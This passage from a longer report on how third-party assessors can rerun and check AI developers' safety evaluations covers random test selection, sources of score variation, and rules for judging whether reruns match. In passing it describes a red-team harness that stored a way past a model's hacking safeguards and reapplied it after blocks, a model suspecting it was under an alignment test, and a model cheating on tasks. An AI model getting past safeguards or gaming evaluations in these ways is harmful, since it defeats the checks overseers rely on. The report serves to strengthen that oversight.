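2. The assessor draws a test in front of both sides, or uses a number that neither controls, such as the next public lottery result.
3. The developer provides access to the drawn test within a day or two.

The developer has to keep all twelve tests ready for a rerun even though the assessor will draw only one. That is a real burden, though a careful developer would keep most of the materials anyway. The access agreement also has to require the developer to allow a rerun of whichever test is drawn. Under terms like Transluce's, where OpenAI can decline requests for further evaluations, the developer could refuse the one test it doesn't want checked.

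Auditing standards suggest how to handle a refusal. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can't examine a selected item asks whether treating it as wrong would change the overall conclusion. If so, the auditor looks for other evidence. In either case, the auditor considers what the reason the item couldn't be examined implies about the company's integrity. An AI assessor should probably do the same rather than quietly draw another test. A replacement is more reasonable when the check doesn't apply to the selected item, and the Australian standard-setter AUASB requires one in that case. This might happen if the developer withdrew the test and the claim it supported before the draw.

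### Combining chosen and random tests

Auditors can combine judgement and chance. Under PCAOB rules, they individually examine the items for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, which is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of everything. They can then sample from the rest, where every item should have a chance of being selected. For the invented developer, a third party could choose test A, test B and the virology test by rank, then draw one of the other nine at random.

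The main objection is that the draw could use a quarter of the budget on something trivial. It has a one in nine chance of picking test C, the spam test. A weighted draw that gave test C one ticket and each of the other eight tests two would cut that chance to 1 in 17, or about 6%, and the developer still couldn't rule out test C being picked.

Filling more places by random draw gives a better chance of catching errors that the ranking missed, but leaves fewer places for the tests that matter most. The table assumes that each test in the draw is equally likely to be picked, and that rerunning a test with an error always exposes it.

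| Tests chosen by rank | Tests drawn at random | Chance of catching a single error among the tests not chosen by rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/9, or 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 2/10, or 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 3/11, or 27% |
| 0 | 4 | 4/12, or 33% |

A fully random selection is more likely to catch an error if there are more of them. There are 495 ways to choose four tests from twelve. If two of the twelve results are wrong, 210 of those selections include neither, so the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − 210/495, or about 58%. The assessor would still have a 42% chance of missing both, and a fully random selection would often leave out tests A and B.

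Choosing three tests by rank and one at random seems a sensible compromise for a budget this small. An 11% chance of detection is low, but it rises if the developer manipulates more tests or does so repeatedly. If the developer had manipulated three of the nine lower-ranked tests, the chance of catching it would be 33%. If it manipulated one lower-ranked test in each of five releases, a fresh draw each time would catch it at least once with probability 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. The random draw deters manipulation only if getting caught has serious consequences for the developer, for instance because the assessor can publish the finding. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, although knowing that any test might be drawn should encourage some care.

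Shallower checks can make up part of the shortfall. If the assessor also regraded the eight tests it hadn't chosen or drawn, with the same 40% chance of exposing an error, the chance of catching a single error among the nine would rise from 11% to about 47%. The regrading would take eight more days, which is as long as two full reruns, so the assessor would have to skip rerunning two of the three tests chosen by rank. Skipping just one would leave time to regrade four of the eight, chosen at random.

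### What four reruns reveal about the other eight tests

Even if all four reruns match the original results, the three tests chosen by rank give no statistical support for concluding that the other eight results are probably right, because the assessor chose those three for being unusual. The PCAOB says auditors can't project results from specially selected items to everything else.

The random test can support such an inference in principle, but one test is far too few. Even if four of the nine lower-ranked results were wrong, the draw would pick a correct one 56% of the time. Four random reruns would be better evidence but still weak. If five of the twelve results were wrong, all four reruns would miss the errors about 7% of the time. If only two were wrong, the assessor would have to rerun nine of the twelve tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

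Auditors usually sample many more items. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatements and projects $60,000 for the whole set. The same method, applied to one test drawn from nine, could only project that all nine were wrong or that none were. The PCAOB can also learn from many more inspections, since it conducts several hundred a year, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Even so, the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* warn readers not to treat a report as assurance that a firm's work is free of other deficiencies.

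An assessor can learn about the remaining tests mainly from the parts they share with the drawn test and from the causes of any errors. A rerun showing that the harness works properly is some evidence for every test that used it. If the drawn test is wrong because someone miscopied a number, the others may be fine, but if the developer discarded unfavourable runs, the assessor has reason to doubt all twelve. Auditors also have to consider whether an error came from carelessness or fraud, and to revise their plans when they find more errors than expected.

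The developer can weaken a random draw by padding its list with trivial tests. Adding nine to a list of nine would cut the chance that a single draw picks any particular original test from 11% to about 6%. The assessor can prevent this by grouping tests according to the claim they support, setting aside groups that no decision depends on, and drawing from the rest.

A draw from the developer's list also can't find a test that isn't on it. PCAOB guidance describes the same problem in accounting, where sampling recorded sales won't reveal sales that a company failed to record. The auditor can instead sample shipping documents and check that each shipment has a matching recorded sale. An AI assessor with enough access could draw from the developer's log of evaluation jobs and ask which reported result each job belongs to. For the invented developer that ran fifteen tests and reported twelve,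 this could lead the assessor to one of the three unreported tests.

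## Why the same test gives different results when run again

Before the assessor compares scores on the four tests it has chosen, it needs to know how far apart two honest runs of the same test can be. Some of the gap may be chance, which averages out if the assessor repeats the test enough times. But repeating the test won't remove any part of the gap that comes from differences between the developer's set-up and the assessor's.

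Much of the best evidence on how sensitive scores are to the set-up comes from ordinary capability benchmarks, and it does not show how dangerous any model is.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it picks according to the model's own probabilities. The picks come from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so in theory the same seed produces the same picks.

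One unusual token early in a reply can change the rest of it. A reply to a dangerous request is more likely to help if it happens to open with "Sure" than if it opens with "Sorry".

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Four fairly small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 replies in all. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply. At temperature 1 alone, the kind of reply varied between seeds on 13% to 24% of requests.

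These figures make a test's total score look less stable than it is. Many of the changes were between refusing and hedging, and when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with mixed replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the total. Suppose the model in the invented test C always refuses 90 of the 100 spam requests and refuses each of the other ten 70% of the time. It will refuse 97 on average, and about nine reruns in ten will give a total between 95 and 99. But the requests it doesn't refuse will vary between runs, so an assessor who compared the runs request by request would find more disagreement than one who compared only the totals.

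The unstable requests, where fewer than 16 of the 20 replies were of the same kind, were mostly ones where it isn't obvious what the model should do. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, a rough method, and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The results of a test full of borderline requests should therefore vary more than those of a test full of blatant ones.

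Chance matters more when a single success is enough to cause harm. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once. In the median case, an attacker repeating the request would expect to need only two attempts. That figure excludes requests the models never complied with, so it overstates how easy attacks are in general. It is still a good reason to ask whether the 59 failed attacks in the invented test B were 59 different messages sent once each or a few messages sent repeatedly.

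Temperature can also change the average result. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suspects this was because the models were less coherent at that setting. An assessor who used a different temperature from the developer could get a different score no matter how many seeds they tried.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

A rerun often fails to reproduce the original word for word, even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random picks. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests got more than one kind of reply at this setting. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical replies to only 18% of the requests.

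The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

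A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A model's reply to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system at that moment, even though no information passes between them.

Rounding rarely matters when one token is clearly the most probable, but it can decide between two that are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

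Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. The answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader checking facts would have passed either.

Small differences can have larger effects when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by around 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.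 Two models that don't reason at length stayed within 2 points on the competition. More precise arithmetic, which rounds less, removed nearly all the variation.

The effect on refusals seems to be much smaller. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three very small models' replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of results on safety prompts changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

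Kadadekar also confirmed the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose results had changed before. With standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with software that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size. Only one person reviewed the replies, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the 0.16% rate isn't a safe estimate for a frontier model. It is also much lower than Larsen's 5% to 12%, probably in part because Larsen compared five replies at a time and used three categories and a grader that was itself inconsistent.

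An assessor that runs the model on its own servers can switch on this kind of deterministic serving, but it slows the model by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Fixing the seed isn't a substitute, because a seed controls the random picks but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. An assessor that reaches the model through a company's ordinary interface may not be able to control the seed or the arithmetic. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) used a provider that offered no effective seed, and the models took different paths when given identical requests at temperature 0.

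### Prompt wording

Models react to individual words as well as to what a request means. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. Replacing one word in each request with a synonym that had no association with harm reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. The experiment targeted the word that did most to trigger each refusal, so a casual rewording would probably have less effect.

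*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) better shows the effect of ordinary rewording. The researchers put an introduction that mentioned a lawyer or a supreme court before each of 200 prompts, then repeated the test with a paraphrased introduction of similar length and style. With the lawyer introduction, a Llama model refused 11 prompts under one wording and 12 under the other, while another model, Apertus, refused 34 and 57. Both wordings produced far more refusals than no introduction, so the paraphrase confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. An assessor that has to reword a developer's prompts should expect a similar result.

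Rewording a prompt has the largest effect when it changes the kind of answer the prompt seems to call for. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), which isn't a safety study, covers requests to recommend local businesses and services. Requests for a list never led to a refusal, but when the request asked for advice or brought up trust, the refusal rate for doctors and nursing homes was between 64% and 84%.

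The 200 questions in the invented virology test differ but share one set of instructions. A quirk in the wording of one question affects the score by at most half a percentage point, but a quirk in the instructions could affect every question, and asking all 200 again with the same instructions wouldn't reveal it.

Wording can also affect how a model interprets the test without changing its score. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with no samples in the versions without that threat.

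### The harness and its tools

The harness determines what the model can do and how much of its earlier work it can use. It can change scores greatly, as recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this benchmark, the model plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules as it plays. The benchmark measures general problem-solving rather than safety, so it serves here only as an illustration.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about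 $19,000 instead of $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. TNW also describes a mistake that an assessor could easily make. Many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a big improvement.

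OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own September results also suggest that the harness understated what the models can do.

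A mismatch in harnesses is more worrying for safety when the developer used a plain harness and the assessor used a better one. The assessor's higher score could then show that the model is more dangerous than the developer thought, even if both ran their tests correctly.

The harness can matter just as much in tests of safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a custom harness. OpenAI says the harness stored a way past the safeguards and kept applying it across messages, even after the system had blocked a request. The method worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. An assessor typing in the attack by hand from a written description might have succeeded less often.

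### The token budget

A larger token budget lets a model try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. This helps most when the model can easily tell whether it has succeeded, as it can in many hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found gains of up to 59% when it increased the budget tenfold. If that figure is a relative improvement, a gain of 59% would raise a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to about 48%.

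When a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, as the institute's was, OpenAI recommends describing it as performance with a particular harness and budget. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. This seems sensible, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may look harmless even though, at $10 an attempt, each success costs $200 on average.

Matching the developer's budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the harnesses differ. TNW reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the ARC-AGI-3 games it solved with both harnesses. A limit that was ample with one harness could therefore be tight with the other.

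### A different checkpoint or changed safeguards

Further training can change the probability of every token a model might produce, even on subjects the training didn't cover. A tightened filter can change results more abruptly, because it may block requests the model previously answered.

It's hard to say how large these effects usually are. Few published results isolate the effect of changing checkpoints on a safety test, probably because outsiders rarely have access to two checkpoints of the same model at once. Developers could measure this fairly easily by running the same test on several checkpoints and publishing all the scores.

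A model can also change without the assessor knowing. Chen's provider didn't offer model versions that were guaranteed to stay the same, so Chen couldn't rule out an update between some of the compared runs, which were at least a day apart. A check over shorter gaps found no drift. An assessor working through a similar interface could send the same 50 questions on the first and last days of testing, but because of chance variation, this would reveal only a fairly large change. A digital fingerprint of the model file is much better evidence if the developer will provide one.

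### The test environment

In many newer tests, the model acts as an agent, working step by step in a simulated computer network or set of apps. These environments have their own clocks, databases and random number generators, so they can behave differently between runs even when the model takes the same actions.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, isolated this effect in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They took the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an older collection and ran it again without calling a model, so the model couldn't cause any differences. They replayed each run twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 284 replays.

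In the first condition, Liu and Lu used the settings declared for the original runs, and only 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and final verdict. In the second, they also reset the environment's random number generator before every step, and 68 matched. Most of the 26 additional matches had failed in the first condition for a trivial reason, such as a login credential that expired at a different time. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap between the two conditions shrank from 26 runs to four. When they compared only the verdicts, 70 runs matched under both conditions, and they couldn't determine the result for the last one.

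This is reassuring about the scores, at least for one benchmark and a set of runs by a 2024 model, but less so about a live rerun. Recorded code continues regardless of what appears on the screen, but a live agent might act differently if it saw a different message. The four remaining runs also had different data in their databases despite receiving the same verdict, which could matter if a later step used that data.

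The simulated people in a test can vary too. Chen studied agents that handled customer service tasks while another AI model played the customer. When the customer used Chinese instead of English, one agent stalled in 13.2% of runs on a set of retail tasks, up from 6.5%. On a set of airline tasks, its stall rate fell from 9.7% to 4.3%. An assessor therefore can't measure the effect of a change in set-up on one test and subtract it from the score on another.

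Chen also translated the instructions, tool descriptions and error messages that the agents had to read. In the retail tasks, this cut stalled runs from 9.8% to 1.8% and raised the success rate by about 5.6 points. Chen presents this as a finding about one configuration, since the two groups of runs took place at different times. Few developers would think to report the language of an error message.

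### The grader

The AI grader can put identical replies in different categories. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical replies at temperature 0. For nine of them, the grader did not put all five replies in the same category. For a Llama model, this happened with only one request in 643.

Inconsistency of this kind averages out over many answers, but a difference in strictness between graders does not. Larsen had two AI models grade the replies of two of the tested models, and the graders agreed 89% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku was stricter about what counted as a refusal. It classed as partial answers 1,580 replies that the other grader counted as refusals. An assessor who replaced one grader with the other would consistently get a different refusal rate.

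A scoring bug can be much worse. Chen found one after running 4,320 customer service tasks. To mark a run, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database and carries out the correct solution for comparison, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which never reads the database again, but Chen's software did, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Fixing the error cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent in first place dropped to third out of four. More reruns with the same software would have produced similarly inflated scores. Chen suggests a quick check for such bugs: score the same finished run twice and see whether the result changes.

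Even when graders make no mistakes, results can differ because of the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. This, too, is a measure of capability rather than safety, and METR doesn't consider the figures robust. METR derives a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths, so reclassifying a few successes on the longest tasks can probably change the estimate a lot. An assessor who didn't know which rule the developer had used couldn't tell whether their results agreed.

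### What more runs can and can't remove

Suppose the invented virology score varies by chance from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the assessor's harness lacks the developer's search tool, and that this lowers the score by 5 points. If the assessor averages nine independent runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1 point (3 ÷ √9), but the 5-point difference remains. Averaging 100 runs would make the result more precise still, but it would not remove that difference.

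A source of variation averages out only if it changes between runs. Server load usually changes if the assessor spreads its runs over several days, but the type of chip doesn't if every run uses the same machine. With deterministic serving and one fixed seed, the assessor could repeat the test 100 times and get the same answers. That would show that the software works as intended, but not whether 56% is a typical score for the model or a lucky one.

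The assessor's extra runs also don't make the developer's original result more precise. If the developer ran the virology test only once, its 56% could be too high or too low by chance. Stored transcripts from any earlier runs would help, which is another reason to ask for them before paying for new runs.

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The assessor should usually start by copying the developer's settings as closely as it can and changing only the seed. If it changes the harness, prompts and grader all at once and gets a different score, it won't know which change was responsible. After this first rerun, it can change one setting at a time if it has the budget.

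| Source of variation | Do more runs average it out? | Setting for a strict rerun | When to vary it on purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of words | Yes, with a new seed each time | Same temperature, new seeds | Always vary the seed |
| Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Only if conditions such as server load change between runs | Same precision and, if possible, same chips | When the model reasons at length |
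| Prompt wording | Only if the runs use several wordings | Exact original prompts | In tests of refusals and other safeguards |
| Harness and tools | No | The developer's harness | When a capability score is just below a threshold |
| Token budget | No | The developer's budget | When the score was still rising at the limit |
| Checkpoint and safeguards | No | The versions the developer tested | When customers get a different version |
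| Test environment | Only its random parts | A fresh copy for every run | When the agent's success may depend on timing or stored data |
| Grader | Only its inconsistency | Same grader, instructions and rule on cheating | When many answers are borderline |

Assessors can decide what to vary first by asking what a real attacker could change. An attacker can rephrase a request, build a better harness, spend more on tokens and keep trying, so a good safety result offers little reassurance if it depends on any of these staying fixed. An attacker can't control the developer's grader and has little reason to care which chips the developer used. Those settings affect only the measurement, so the assessor can normally leave them alone after matching them. The grader may still be worth varying, because regrading stored answers takes little effort.

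The developer may not have recorded every setting. OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report includes the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, number of attempts and time allowed, and few people would remember all of these months later. If nobody knows whether the invented virology test allowed 2,000 or 20,000 tokens per question, the assessor can run it both ways. Scores of 55% and 57% would mean the missing detail hardly matters. If the scores were 48% and 64%, the developer's 56% would be impossible to interpret without that detail, and the assessor should report both scores and the reason they differ.

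## How many runs are enough, and what counts as a match

Suppose the assessor reruns the invented test A, on which the developer's model answered 126 of 300 questions correctly (42%), and gets 147 (49%). The developer could call this a match because both scores are below the 50% threshold, while a critic could call it a mismatch because the score has moved most of the way to that threshold. Both readings are defensible, and if nobody agreed on a criterion beforehand, whoever writes the report will probably pick the one they prefer.

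### Fixing the match rule before the rerun

A match rule is the criterion for saying that two results agree. The assessor should write it down before the rerun starts and give the developer a dated copy. The rule should specify which scores to compare, how far apart they can be, how many runs to do, how to count refusals and crashed runs, and which results would be inconclusive. The assessor can look at the developer's score, but not its own, before writing the rule, because a sensible tolerance depends on how close the developer's score is to the threshold.

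Researchers often don't say what counts as a match. In *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026), Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi searched for replications published between 2021 and 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. Six gave a clear basis for their verdict, three didn't, and one was unclear. In one, the researchers declared success on expert judgement without stating any criteria. In another, they compared correlation coefficients in detail but never said how large a difference would have counted as a failure.

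Three of the ten mainly pooled the old and new data without first checking whether they agreed. Pooling the two runs of test A would give 273 correct answers out of 600, or 45.5%, which looks comfortably safe and hides the disagreement between the runs.

Ten papers from one database, all coded by one researcher, can't show how common these problems are. But Destefanis and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which replications involving the original researchers reported confirmation about eight times as often as replications by outsiders. That gap may come partly from differences in procedure and partly from flexible criteria. The possibility of flexible criteria is a reason to be wary when a developer reruns its own test and reports that the result held up.

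### Three possible rules

The most familiar rule is that two results match if there is no statistically significant difference between them. To apply it, the assessor needs the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions:

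standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For two independent scores, the assessor squares both standard errors, adds them, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96 to get the 95% margin. If the model's true ability is the same both times, the gap between the scores will be smaller than this margin about 95% of the time.

This rule is flawed because smaller samples make a match more likely. Suppose the assessor had asked the model only 30 new questions and it got 18 right, or 60%. The developer's standard error is 2.8 points and the assessor's is 8.9, so the margin is about 18.4 points. The gap between the two scores is 18 points, so the results "match", even though the new score is ten points above the danger threshold. An assessor that wanted to please its client could get a match just by running a very small test.

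Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a significance test can give grounds for rejecting its starting assumption but can't confirm that assumption. If the starting assumption is that a system complies, the burden of proof falls on the auditor, and the company has no incentive to hand over more data. Assuming non-compliance instead gives the company a reason to provide evidence. They criticise New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which by their account calls for statistically significant audits without specifying the starting assumption.

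The second rule reverses the burden by counting two results as a match only if the difference is within a stated tolerance, say five points, after allowing for chance. The assessor calculates the range of differences compatible with the data. The results match if the whole range is within five points either way, and they don't match if the whole range is outside those limits. Anything else is inconclusive, and Destefanis and colleagues want researchers to report that verdict openly. A small sample gives a wide range, so it leads to an inconclusive verdict instead of a match.

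The tolerance for a match should depend on the decision at stake. A tolerance of ten points would be useless for test A, because the developer's score is only eight points below the threshold, but it might be fine for a score of 12%.

The third rule is that two results match if they lead to the same decision. Its advantage is that the decision is what people care about. But if the threshold is 50%, scores of 12% and 49% would match, while 49% and 51% wouldn't. The rule also has to allow for chance, because a score just below the threshold doesn't show that the model's true ability is below it.

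The assessor can test whichever rule it chooses on two runs that should agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples of the same model, and fixes its tolerances in advance. If the rule often reports a mismatch between two of the assessor's own runs of test A, it is too strict or the runs are too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, notes that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

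### Test A with new questions

The right margin for test A depends on whether the assessor used the developer's 300 questions or wrote 300 new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance variation. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because a test includes only some of the possible questions, and another set might have been easier or harder.

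With new questions, both kinds affect the comparison. Miller's formula covers both together:

- For the developer's run, 0.42 × 0.58 / 300 = 0.000812.
- For the assessor's run, 0.49 × 0.51 / 300 = 0.000833.
- The sum is 0.001645, and its square root is 0.0406, or about 4.06 points.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 × 4.06, or about 7.9 points.

The observed seven-point difference is smaller than the margin, so the results are compatible. The true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.9 to 14.9 points. The results support the developer only weakly, since an increase of 14.9 points would put the model well over the threshold.

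The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions came as 60 laboratory scenarios with five questions each, a single error about one scenario might make all five answers wrong. In the worst case, the test would provide only 60 independent results, and the margin would grow to almost 18 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

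### Test A with the same questions

If the assessor reuses the developer's questions, the comparison contains little data noise, because a hard question is equally hard in both runs. The remaining noise is mainly prediction noise.

For a question that the model answers correctly with probability *q*, the variance from run to run is *q* × (1 − *q*). This is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and 0.25 if it is right half the time. Assume that the average over test A's 300 questions is 0.06. That would be the case if, for example, the model effectively tossed a coin on 24% of the questions and never wavered on the rest. Then:

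- Each run's score has a variance of 0.06 / 300 = 0.0002.
- The difference between two runs has a variance of 0.0004, so its standard error is 0.02, or 2 points.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 × 2, or about 3.9 points.

The seven-point difference is now well outside the margin, so the results aren't compatible. Counting the questions on which the two runs disagree leads to the same conclusion. With an average variance of 0.06, two runs that differ only by chance would get different marks on about 36 of the 300 questions, split roughly equally between gains and losses. A net gain of 21 correct answers would need something like 29 gains and 8 losses, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided split.

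So the same two scores are compatible if the replication used new questions but not if it reused the original ones, because reusing the questions makes the comparison more sensitive. It can then detect a change in the model, the harness or the grader that a comparison using new questions would miss. Wang gives a real example from a comparison of two different models. On a coding test with 164 questions, the models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

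The figure of 0.06 is an assumption, and the assessor should check it by running the test at least twice. The conclusion is fairly robust to this assumption, because the average variance would have to be above 0.19 for a seven-point difference to fall within the margin. Variation that the formula leaves out, such as differences in prompts or graders, is a more serious concern. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the same were true of test A, the correct margin would be between 6.5 and 9.8 points instead of 3.9, and the mismatch would be much less certain.

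### Why 49% doesn't show that the model is below the threshold

The decision hasn't been confirmed, even though both scores are below 50%. On its own, the assessor's score has a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51 / 300), or 2.9 points, so the 95% range for the true score on questions of this kind runs from about 43% to 55%.

If the policy is read as referring only to these 300 questions, only prediction noise counts, and the range narrows to between 46.2% and 51.8%, which still includes the threshold. The developer's original 42% was much stronger evidence, because its range ended below 48% even with data noise included.

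The table shows the result each of the three rules would give for the two versions of the rerun. The decision rule appears twice, with and without an allowance for chance.

| Match rule | 300 new questions | The same 300 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No significant difference | Match | Mismatch |
| Difference within 5 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Same decision, judged by the scores alone | Match | Match |
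| Same decision, allowing for chance | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

An assessor who chooses the rule after the rerun could report any of the three verdicts. For a test with a threshold, it seems best to commit to two rules before the rerun and report the results of both. The tolerance rule checks whether the rerun reproduces the developer's number, and the decision rule with an allowance for chance checks whether it supports the same decision.

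### Planning the number of runs

Before starting, the assessor should also check whether its plan could produce a clear answer. With the same 300 questions, a tolerance of five points and one run on each side, the margin is 3.9 points, so the results match only if the scores are within about one point of each other. Even if nothing is wrong, that would happen only about four times in ten, and nearly all the other results would be inconclusive.

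If the third party averaged four of its own runs, the margin would fall to 3.1 points and the chance of a match would rise to about three in four. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the developer's single run. If the developer also supplied four runs, the margin would fall to 2.0 points, and two sets of honestly reported results would almost always match.

When a score is very close to the threshold, the assessor may need a lot of data to show which side the model is on. If the model averaged 49%, the assessor would need about 9,600 new questions to show that its ability on questions of this kind was below 50%. Eight runs would be enough to show only that its average on the original 300 was below 50%. Few developers have 9,600 good questions about dangerous bacteria, so it may be easier for them to treat a score of 49% as crossing the threshold.

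More runs reduce only prediction noise. In an example by Miller with questions that range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, and asking it four times halves it. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

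### Test B: what zero successes can show

The formulas above don't work for the invented test B, which had 0 successes in 59 attempts. A score of 0% gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the result has no uncertainty.

The assessor can instead ask how high the true success rate could be without making 59 failures implausible. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all 59 fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.95%. So with 95% confidence, the success rate is below about 5%. To get a lower bound from clean attempts alone, the assessor needs many more of them:

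| Upper bound on the success rate | Clean attempts needed | Chance that 100 further attempts include a success, if the rate equals the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 3% | 99 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

Even after 59 failures, the true success rate could be high enough that an attacker with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed, as the last column shows.

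If the assessor makes another 59 attempts on the same safeguards and they all fail, it can combine the two sets, and the bound drops to about 2.5%. Combining them is valid only if the developer reported every attempt.

The rule that results match if they don't differ significantly is especially bad for tests like this. Under the standard exact test for small counts, the assessor would need six successes in 59 attempts for the difference from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Five successes would count as a match, even though about one attempt in twelve had broken safeguards that the developer reported as unbroken. For test B, it would be better to count any confirmed success as a mismatch, and to treat a rerun with no successes as confirming only the upper bound on the success rate that its number of attempts supports.

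### Related attempts and adaptive attackers

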